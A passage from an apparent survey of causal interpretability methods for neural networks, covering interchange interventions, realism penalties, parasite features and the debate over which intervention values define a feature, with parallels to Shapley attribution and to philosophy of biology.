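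They also tried a version of the penalty that compares only the coordinates assigned to each variable. They used artificial activations whose ten classes form a grid, with two values of one feature and five of the other. Training DAS on behaviour alone left an earth mover's distance of 0.032 between altered and natural activations along those two features, compared with 0.007 when training on the penalty alone. Interchange intervention accuracy was about the same, at 99.7 and 99.9 percent. Alignment maps trained on the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

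This result is useful because it shows that equally accurate maps can differ in how natural their states are. But it comes from a simple artificial task, and Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways. The target can also be a bad one. In their ReLU example, the average of the two class-A states scores 0, so matching the target perfectly would put the network outside class A.

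The penalty also needs natural inputs with the intended combination of values. No such inputs exist for a city in both Japan and Europe. Even for Alpaca, the existing dataset contained few suitable inputs, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more.

Applying the penalty to the whole activation can make features harder to separate. In the correlated network, the only natural state with F = 2 also has B = 1. A penalty that pulls towards this state rewards an alignment map that lowers B whenever it raises F. Comparing only each feature's own coordinates avoids this, but then the penalty no longer measures whether the combination of feature values is natural.

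Liu and Chen instead added a penalty on GPT-2's later layers, which trained DAS to keep the feed-forward activations there close to those on natural prompts with the intended answer. On pronouns, with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. DAS still succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time, down from 94 to 98 percent. This is the best evidence so far that a realism requirement can steer DAS to the right mechanism. But when the searches were barred from the main directions, 92 to 100 percent of the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

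#### Projecting with a generative model

Another approach changes the state first and repairs it afterwards. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a diffusion model on a language model's activations. Diffusion models learn the distribution of their training data by learning to remove noise from it. Image diffusion models can make an unrealistic picture realistic while keeping its content, and Luo and colleagues similarly use theirs to move steered activations back towards natural ones. Their method doesn't require activations to follow straight lines or any other simple shape.

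The repair can prevent the experiment from isolating a feature's effect. In the correlated network, setting F to 2 on the base (0, 3) gives (2, 3), which is 2 away from each of the two natural states, (0, 3) and (2, 1). Moving to (0, 3) cancels the intervention, and moving to (2, 1) changes B as well as F, so neither move shows what F does while B stays at 3.

An approximate repair may not remove hidden pathways either. Liu and Chen point out that the method checks an activation only where the researcher changed it, and their results show that interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism can produce activations very close to natural ones there.

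#### Following curved paths

Some concepts seem to lie along curves in activation space. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. An experimenter who wants intermediate values can take them from the circle instead.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The experiment moves from one day's average activation to another's in 50 steps, along either a straight line or a fitted curve. The model's predictions pass through neighbouring days in order along the curve, but jump between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line.

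*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar difference for activations that encode the mean of a probability distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Steering along a straight line moved the model's predictions far from distributions of that kind, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. In terms of modularity, the straight path changed other properties of the predictions as well as the mean.

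In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the distance between activations along the data with the straight-line distance. On a semicircle of radius 1, for example, the ends are about 3.14 apart along the curve and 2 apart in a straight line. They found that how much the two distances differ varies between concepts, and that their curved steering method outperformed a linear one most clearly where the difference was large.

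Restricting interventions to a fitted curve allows values that no input has produced, such as those between Tuesday and Wednesday, but excludes most of the surrounding space. The researcher then has to treat position on the curve as a single feature. On a circle, for example, the horizontal and vertical coordinates can't vary independently, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Interventions that stay on the circle therefore can't show whether later layers use the two coordinates for different purposes.

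Moving along a path between average activations also changes anything else that tends to vary with the concept. If prompts about Friday were usually more cheerful than prompts about Tuesday, moving from one to the other would change the mood as well as the day. The predicted days could still be in perfect order, so the researcher would have to measure mood separately to detect the change.

A swap can mislead even when the whole state is realistic. In the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe, the direction that changes the output is already active on natural inputs, so the swap doesn't rely on a dormant direction.

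## Features that pass although every patched value is real

Interchange interventions insert only values that real inputs produce, but a flexible enough alignment map can make almost any feature pass them. Sutter and colleagues proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. Linear maps are less flexible but can also make the wrong feature pass, sometimes while leaving the network in a state that ordinary inputs produce.

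### Matching any network to any algorithm

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never give the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it without a tie.
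4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the algorithm's answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third can fail because, in some language models, some tokens can never be the most probable.

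To see how the proof works, suppose a network receives two bits and outputs 1 if they differ, and its middle layer has two activations. We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 0 to 3 and choose an alignment map that gives input k the coordinates (k, k), so each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. The first coordinate is the feature we test, and the second is left over.

Copying the first coordinate from input 3 into input 0 gives (3, 0). No input has these coordinates, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activation vector they stand for. Whoever designs the map can choose, and the choice depends on the algorithm:

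- One algorithm stores the first bit and compares it with the second. With the first bit from 11 and the second from 00, it outputs 1. The designer therefore assigns (3, 0) to an unused activation vector on which the network outputs 1.
- Another algorithm stores whether both bits are 1. It outputs 1 if at least one input bit is 1 and the stored value is false. With the stored value from 11 and the input 00, it outputs 0, so the designer assigns (3, 0) to a vector on which the network outputs 0.

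The designer can fill in each of these 12 mixed pairs the same way. The network then passes every interchange test for whichever algorithm the designer chose.

The designer always has enough vectors to choose from. Networks are continuous, so if a vector clearly produces some output, all the vectors in a small region around it produce the same output. Each region contains uncountably many vectors, and the inputs and the swaps between them need only countably many. In a deeper network, the proof repeats this step at each layer, and the leftover coordinates carry the information that later variables need.

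The map in this construction works like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Every inserted value is realized, but the construction is designed to send each new combination of values to a vector that no input produces. Allowing only realized states would exclude all 12 mixed pairs, and the feature would pass vacuously, as F does in the correlated network.

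The theorem covers only the input-restricted definitions because its proof relies on a countable list of interventions, and an unrestricted definition also allows values from whole ranges of real numbers, which are uncountable.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

An existence proof doesn't show that training can find such a map. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with three kinds of map. The first used neurons as they are, the second used rotations, and the third used reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but invertible by design.

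The first test used the hierarchical equality task, with vectors of four numbers instead of shapes. In a trained network, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers with the nonlinear map, but fell substantially in the third layer with rotations. A researcher using only rotations might have concluded that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. The most complex map also scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights, which hadn't learned the task.

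These networks don't meet the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The result is possible because every tested run passes through the map, which can send the altered coordinates to activations that give the right answer even if the network would have got the input wrong.

For one algorithm, which stores the whole first vector, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with every map. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million, so the information seemed to be present. When they trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 percent on those examples, but it never got above 55 percent on the full training set. They think the map was too small to fit the complicated function that the theorem requires.

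In the second task, the model completes a sentence that mentions two names, and the algorithm stores whether the repeated name came first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening in the middle layer. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

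The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before and after that point. Rotations scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that rotations measure something the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize this intuition. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have supplied part of the solution.

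### Constraints on the map

Philosophers met this problem in early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its changes of state to the computation's steps. Critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find, and many philosophers concluded that the criteria had to be stricter (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Causal abstraction adds interventions to the criteria, but researchers still have to decide which mappings to admit, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think generalization and prediction are the best guides.

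When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the two-name task on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, although the same kind of map had scored perfectly on new sentences with familiar names. A held-out test set can therefore detect such a map only if the test inputs differ from the training inputs in a way that a lookup table couldn't handle.

Another option is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the feature linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers never agreed on how to solve the same problem with probes, where a large enough probe can memorize its answers.

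Some constraints concern how a map handles distance or location. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If an alignment map and its inverse both had to meet that condition, the map could only be a rotation or reflection. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable, and that constructive abstraction adds this location information through its separate groups. But the maps in the theorem also give each variable its own coordinate, so requiring separate locations gives no protection when the change of coordinates is unrestricted.

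### Parasite features

Even linear maps can join two unrelated directions into one apparent feature. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe the two ingredients:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. Activations have a reading above some positive threshold if the property is present and below the matching negative threshold if it isn't.
- A steering direction controls an output. Pushing activations far enough one way along it gives one behaviour, and pushing them far enough the other way gives the opposite behaviour.

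A parasite feature uses differences along a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, although the two directions are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues don't define this independence exactly, but they offer two signs of it. Either the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

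The first example adds one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If an alignment map mixes this neuron with the direction for the verb's number, patching the mixed feature's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the verb from "is" to "are".

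We can reproduce this with two numbers. Let g be −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and let n be −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The network ignores g and chooses a plural verb when n is positive. We define the feature u = g + n and keep g fixed when we swap u.

The base "man" has gender g = −1 and number n = −1, so u = g + n = −2. The source "woman" has g = +1 and n = −1, so u = 0. Setting u to 0 while g stays at −1 forces n to become +1. This produces (−1, +1), the ordinary state for "men", and the verb becomes plural. Both the inserted value and the whole state occur on real inputs, yet the patch makes gender appear to control the verb.

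This version is easy to rule out with a plural source. If the source is "men" instead of "woman", u is again 0, and the swap makes the verb plural although both subjects are masculine. u passes as a gender feature only if every subject is singular, because it then equals g − 1 and so determines gender.

A better-designed map passes this check. It swaps g itself and keeps n − g fixed, so n must rise whenever g does. The table compares both maps with the results we would expect if masculine subjects took singular verbs and feminine subjects took plural ones.

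| Base | Source | Expected verb | Swap u, keep g | Swap g, keep n − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man (−1, −1) | woman (+1, −1) | plural | (−1, +1), plural | (+1, +1), plural |
| man (−1, −1) | men (−1, +1) | singular | (−1, +1), plural | (−1, −1), singular |
| women (+1, +1) | man (−1, −1) | singular | (+1, −3), singular | (−1, −1), singular |

The second map passes all three tests, and its swaps produce only realized states here. The feature it swaps is exactly gender, and the false result comes entirely from what it keeps fixed. Running the network normally would still show that the hypothesis is false, because the network outputs "is" after "woman".

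Sutter and colleagues use a map of this second kind to prove that parasite features exist under fairly general conditions. If the discriminative direction d and the steering direction s are perpendicular, the swap is

a_new = a_base + ⟨d, a_source − a_base⟩(d + λs).

The intervention reads the difference between source and base along d, then writes that difference along d and λ times that difference along s. λ must be large enough that swaps between classes change the output, but small enough that swaps within a class don't.

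Suppose the readings along d are between 0.9 and 1.1 for one class and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the other. Along s, natural activations stay between −1 and 1, and the output is sure to switch only above 2 or below −2. Two inputs from different classes differ by at least 1.8 along d, so λ = 2 pushes the base by at least 3.6 along s, which is enough to pass a threshold from anywhere in the natural range. Inputs from the same class differ by at most 0.2, so the push is at most 0.4, too little to reach either threshold.

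A rotation can't amplify a difference in this way. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the two classes to be much further apart along d. In this example, each class would have to be more than 3 away from zero. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, but not completely safe.

### Agreement and addition in language models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The experimenter swaps one of the two resulting coordinates.

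In the first, deliberately absurd task, the subject's gender determines the verb's number. In Pythia-1B, the new maps steered the verb more strongly than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps using the new maps in the best layer typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the new maps multiplied the odds by about 12 and rotations by about 13, so the extra flexibility made no real difference. Higher odds don't always make the intended form the more likely one.

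All the subjects in this experiment were singular, so the experiment didn't include the "man" and "men" pair that exposes u. The training data did include same-gender pairs, for which the swap was supposed to change nothing.

Same-class pairs gave mixed results in another task, where the model judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the sentence's topic, food or entertainment, control the sentiment judgment. Swaps between topics made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other one. Swaps within a topic should have had no effect if the topic feature were real, but they also changed the relative probabilities, typically by a factor of about 4, so testing such pairs would have given a researcher some warning.

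The second main task, MIB's addition task, is more worrying because it is plausible that Llama-3.1-8B stores the carried 1. Rotations failed to find a good carry feature, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked reliably at layer 20.

Three checks suggest that this feature is a parasite:

- **Other shifts:** Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry change the answer by every amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Each map worked at least 96.6 percent of the time. No sensible addition algorithm changes the answer by 7 when it carries, so the success with 10 is weak evidence for a real carry feature.
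- **Geometry:** They moved sums to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 were separated along the other diagonal, and ordinary sums lay outside both regions. For a real feature, the agreement between a verb and its subject's number, the inputs already lay in the regions matching their outputs.
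- **Ablation:** Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13.

The first check is the most convincing, because it shows directly that the method would have confirmed false hypotheses. The ablation is slightly less convincing. The fall to 98.8 percent is larger than random removals usually cause, so the dimensions may play a small part when the model adds numbers, and Sutter and colleagues note that other components may have compensated for the loss. They also don't conclude that the model has no carry feature, since it might store one nonlinearly.

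### Whether other values would reject these features

The ablation of the carry feature set both coordinates to zero. This zero ablation is the only direct evidence in the two papers on whether a different set of values would reject such features, and it counts against the carry feature. If the model had relied on those dimensions to carry, it should have got many more sums wrong.

Ablation wouldn't always work this well. If the four combinations of gender and number are equally common, the mean of u is 0, so mean and zero ablation both set u to 0. With g fixed, n becomes −g, which gives "man" a plural verb and "women" a singular one. Half of all verbs come out wrong, and a researcher who believed that u controlled the verb would see this as confirmation. Setting both g and n to zero would also disrupt the verbs, because the network uses n. Ablation exposed the carry feature because addition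 barely depended on either of the feature's dimensions.

Parasites are less likely to pass when the patched values are arbitrary. For example, under the map that swaps g and keeps n − g fixed, setting g to 5 on the base "woman" raises n from −1 to 3 and makes the verb plural. A value of 5 can only count as feminine, so the verb should have stayed singular. The carry feature should fail in a similar way. If a large value pushed a sum that already carries a 1, such as 27 + 64, into the region where answers rise by 10, the result would be 101 instead of 91, but the algorithm has no second carry to add.

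Genuine features can fail at extreme values, as the normalization example showed, so failing there doesn't show that a feature is a parasite. Values slightly beyond the natural range are more useful for telling the two apart. Pushing a genuine number feature further in the plural direction should leave a plural verb plural, whereas a parasite may start to change the output as soon as activations leave the natural range.

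For the unrestricted maps in the theorem, adding the mean, zero or even every fraction to the value set would probably make no difference. The list of interventions would still be countable, so the designer could assign each new combination to an unused vector with the required output, provided that later layers kept the new states distinct. The proof excludes only a continuous range of values, and an experiment that tries values one at a time can test only finitely many. With maps this flexible, restricting the map does more than changing the value set.

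## Arguments about what a definition of a feature should cover

Researchers must agree on which features are wrong before experiments can show that a set of intervention values lets wrong features pass. Often they don't agree, because they have different ideas about what "feature" should cover.

One idea is that a feature is part of the computation the network performs. The side terms in the low-value and gap networks contribute nothing on real inputs, so a definition that rejects F because of them seems to describe computation the network doesn't perform in practice. Realized values also have a known meaning in the algorithm, unlike, for example, a value of 40 in a neuron that represents a truth value.

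The opposing idea is that a mechanism includes how a system would respond in new conditions. Researchers test only a sample of the inputs a model will meet. If the definition depends on that sample, adding a document to the dataset can stop a feature from being modular. Other researchers think neither idea is right in general, because the right intervention values depend on what someone is claiming.

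Researchers who explain models through their inputs have argued about almost the same choice, using examples simple enough to work through by hand.

### The dispute over input attribution

Input attribution divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, such as a loan applicant's age and income. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and reward each member of a team for what they add. The inputs join one at a time, and each gets the average change it makes when it joins, taken over all possible orders. This requires a value v(S) for the model's output when only the inputs in S have joined. The model can't run on part of an input, so the researcher has to fill in the rest:

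- observational: v(S) = the average output over real inputs that have the given values for S
- interventional: v(S) = the average output when the given values for S are combined with the remaining values of randomly drawn inputs

The interventional method splices inputs together, much as resample ablation splices activations.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional method with a model that receives two bits and outputs the first. In the data, the two bits are always equal, and they are 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the values are:

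| Bits that have joined | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the observational method, the second bit adds 0.5 if it joins before the first bit and nothing if it joins after. Its credit is the average, 0.25, although the model never uses it. Under the interventional method, its credit is 0. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The numbers cause the output regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, and an experimenter can enter a pair that never occurs there.

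Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for the observational method and count it as an advantage that the method always gives the same explanation to two models that agree on the data. For example, a model that outputs the first bit and a model that outputs the second never differ on real inputs. The observational method gives each bit 0.25 in both models, while the interventional method gives 0.5 to whichever bit the model outputs. So the two groups disagree about whether models that differ only on inputs that never occur should count as different.

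Frye and colleagues worry that the interventional method can hide bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the input for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. In the fine-tuned version, the interventional credit for sex was zero, because changing that entry no longer changed the prediction. The observational method gave similar explanations for both versions. This reflects the fact that if the original model treated men and women differently, the fine-tuned one still does, because it can infer sex from the other entries.

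Splicing can also create artificial outliers, which is a problem when the model being explained is an outlier detector. Frye and colleagues generated data points with 20 features, all noisy copies of one hidden bit. In rare outliers, the first five features copied the opposite bit. A detector found every outlier, and the right explanation for each was the first five features. The interventional method ranked some other feature among the top five in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two thirds when there was more. The observational method made far fewer errors. The interventional method did worse because combining features from two ordinary points often breaks the correlation between them, so its calculation included many artificial outliers.

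*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice depends on the application. In its first example, a model predicts whether borrowers will default. Simulated applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and their predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising, because the test changes the model's inputs separately.

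Their second example used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that tends to use a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the others. The observational method found more of the 40 genes than the interventional method, because it gives some credit to genes the model ignored. But a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with the interventional method, and took seconds to fit instead of hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to train a different model than to change the explanation method.

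An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports describing observational values as true to the data. They trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of ten facts about a person's drug use, to predict whether the person had taken LSD. The accuracy each fact added across these models agreed with its observational credit in a single model trained on all ten. The credit measured how informative the fact was rather than how that single model used it.

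*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy published in 2026, still recommends both methods, interventional values for debugging and finding mechanisms, and observational values for measuring predictive importance. It also describes a compromise that computes the interventional quantity using only combinations that lie on the data. In the two-bit example, this compromise brings back the original error. The only such combination with a second bit of 1 is (1, 1), so v is 1 when the second bit joins first, and the unused bit gets 0.25 again.

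### Where the parallel breaks

Interchange interventions belong on the interventional side of this dispute because they combine parts of different inputs, although researchers often defend them as the realistic choice. The rule that allows only realized states is closer to the observational method and has the same weakness, which is that it can credit something the network doesn't use. Under this rule, F passes in the network that computes y₁ as 3 − B and never uses F, just as the unused bit gets credit under the observational method.

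The case for being true to the data is much weaker for hidden activations than for inputs such as genes and incomes. Those inputs exist outside the model, and a researcher may care more about them than about the model, but a hidden activation exists only in the network, so a claim about what it does is a claim about the model. Chen and colleagues favour the interventional method for most work that aims to explain a model.

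Unnatural states are a bigger concern inside a network, however. If an applicant submits a form that claims an age of 19 and forty years of work experience, the bank's model has to respond. But no whole number puts the divisibility network in the state (1, 0), so only an experimenter can create that state. Frye and colleagues' complaint that splicing runs a model outside its "domain of validity" is therefore stronger for activations than for inputs.

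The two sides of the attribution dispute also agree on what the features are, because the features are the columns of a table, whereas inside a network the researcher chooses the coordinates. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors, since the two methods then agree and splicing creates no unrealistic inputs. An alignment map could rewrite activations in this way, but independent coordinates may not be the ones a researcher wants. In the correlated network, for example, F and the total T = F + B are statistically independent, but in those coordinates F controls both outputs, not only y₁.

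Credit and modularity also measure different things, since a feature can get a lot of credit for one output and still disturb another. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest difference in the output between any two settings of the feature. Under this definition, modularity requires F to have no causal relevance to y₂. But in the gap network, that relevance is 0 if F can only be set to 0 or 4, and rises to 5 if F can also take any value in between, so this definition also needs a value set.

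### Inputs that nobody has sampled

The argument from new conditions is strong against a definition that depends on a sample. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used resample ablation to look for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuits for sentences with two names and for Python documentation failed to match the model even on harmless inputs from the original tasks, and an average over a sample can hide such failures.

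The argument supports testing every value that some possible input would produce, but no others. These usually include values missing from the sample, but not every real number. Suppose an unsampled input gives F = 2 in the gap network. The side term is then part of how the network handles its inputs, and F should fail. If no possible input gives F = 2, no input will ever activate the side term, and the argument gives no reason to test that value.

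Nobody can list every activation value that inputs to a large language model can produce, because there are too many possible texts. Researchers can only approximate the set, for example by searching for unusual inputs or testing the range between observed values. People who plan to steer or edit a model have a separate reason to consider values outside this set, because their interventions will create states that no input produces.

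### Actual and potential difference-makers

Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about genes. A cell needs many molecules to produce a trait, but biologists usually name genes as the cause and treat everything else as background. Waters (2007) argues in *Causes that Make a Difference* that biologists have a reason for this beyond bias. If one gene varies in a laboratory population of fruit flies and accounts for all the differences in eye colour, Waters calls it an actual difference-maker. Other molecules that affect eye colour are only potential difference-makers if they are the same in every fly.

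The definition includes a test very close to an interchange intervention. X is an actual difference-maker for Y if changing X in some individuals to a value that another individual already has would change Y. If the individuals are inputs and the population is a dataset, resampling finds actual difference-makers. Zero ablation can also find potential difference-makers, such as the connection in the small Tracr model that carries only character positions.

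The distinction doesn't rule out badly chosen features. The mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network passes Waters's test because its value varies between inputs and copying that value changes the output. Biologists mostly avoid this problem because they start with genes and molecules rather than inventing mixtures of them.

Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, objects that Waters's categories depend on the population. Reticulocytes, which develop into red blood cells, make only haemoglobin. The messenger RNA that specifies the protein doesn't vary among them, so it isn't an actual difference-maker, although it seems to do the same job there as in any other cell. Similarly, if every text in a dataset is French, resampling a language feature changes nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that the feature plays no part in producing French.

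Another objection is that choosing a population settles part of the answer. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, argues that the range of values a cause can take is part of what defines it, so choosing the population partly defines the cause. Northcott accepts that the facts determine the rest. The choice of dataset affects features in the same way. The researcher chooses the dataset, but the facts then determine whether a feature is modular on it.

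Northcott draws on Woodward's view that a causal relation, such as the rule for friction on a sliding block, only has to hold over a range of interventions. By this standard, a feature can be modular for activations between 0 and 4 even if it is not modular at 300, as long as the researcher states the range.

Weber argues that allowing every possible intervention is too permissive. Transfer RNA puts a protein's building blocks in place using a code that is almost the same in all living things. In principle, someone could make any protein sequence from the same messenger RNA by repeatedly replacing a cell's transfer RNA while the cell builds the protein. If this intervention counted, transfer RNA would control proteins as precisely as messenger RNA does, although biologists don't think of transfer RNA as carrying the instructions.

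Weber therefore proposes an intermediate range that covers only "biologically normal" interventions, which could happen through natural processes such as mutation and which let the organism survive. For a network, the first condition resembles requiring that some possible input could produce the value. The survival condition is harder to carry over. If it excluded any value that disrupts the rest of the network, it would exclude F = 2 in the gap network, because that value disturbs y₂. F would then pass only because the researcher had excluded the evidence against it.

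A definition that gives a score needs a probability distribution over the intervention values as well as their range. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) measure how precisely a cause controls its effect, and show that this measure isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's values. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber discusses their example of a fruit fly gene whose RNA copies the cell can cut and rejoin in 38,016 ways. Among the neurons of a fly's brain, this process scores 15.2 bits, while the DNA scores 0 because it is the same in every cell. The 15.2 figure assumes that all the variants are equally common, which Weber considers unlikely. Weber also thinks that scores based on actual variation depend too much on the population to allow systematic comparisons. Approximate transformations, the scored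 version of causal abstraction, need a distribution over interventions for the same reason.

### Whether each question has one correct ablation

If the range depends on the purpose, each purpose may have its own correct ablation. Grant and colleagues hold that the harm done by an unnatural activation depends on the claim being made. In a post that started a forum discussion of the more general question, Miller and colleagues wrote that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit, because the type of ablation determines the task the circuit has to perform.

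A commenter replied that there is a correct ablation if the question is clear enough. For example, a researcher who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation, and one interested in the worst case should use the most harmful values. Miller and colleagues agreed and said this was the point they had been trying to make.

The commenter doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except to save compute when approximating resampling, or the average output over many resampled values. Miller and colleagues answered that resampling takes no more compute than using the mean, and that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The mean can also be a poor approximation, as in the gap network, where the mean activates the side term and resampled values don't.

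A comment on the same post pointed out that "mean ablation" is incomplete without a dataset, and Miller and colleagues accepted the correction.

The commenter is right that some questions have one correct ablation, but those questions already mostly specify which values to use. "Is F modular?" doesn't determine the values unless we make it more specific, as in "Does y₂ stay the same when F takes its values from other inputs in this dataset and B stays fixed?" The commenter's position is therefore very close to the view that modularity is relative to a value set.

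If a definition lets researchers choose any range of intervention values, they can choose one in which their feature passes. Beckers and Halpern identified this risk in lists of allowed interventions. Researchers can reduce it by choosing the values before the experiment and explaining how those values fit the purpose of the study.

### What researchers should state

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, as well as the class of interventions. For example, a steering experiment can measure how a model's answers change as researchers add more of a direction to its activations. Showing that the model itself uses that direction to represent honesty requires a different quantity.

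Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong. The study was a pilot, and the researchers judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

They also ask for the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. They compare the problem to telling a magnetized iron filing from an unmagnetized one, which takes a magnet because the two look and weigh the same. Similarly, an interchange intervention can distinguish the two divisibility networks that agree on every whole number, but distinguishing the low-value network from a copy without its side term requires setting F to a value that no input produces.
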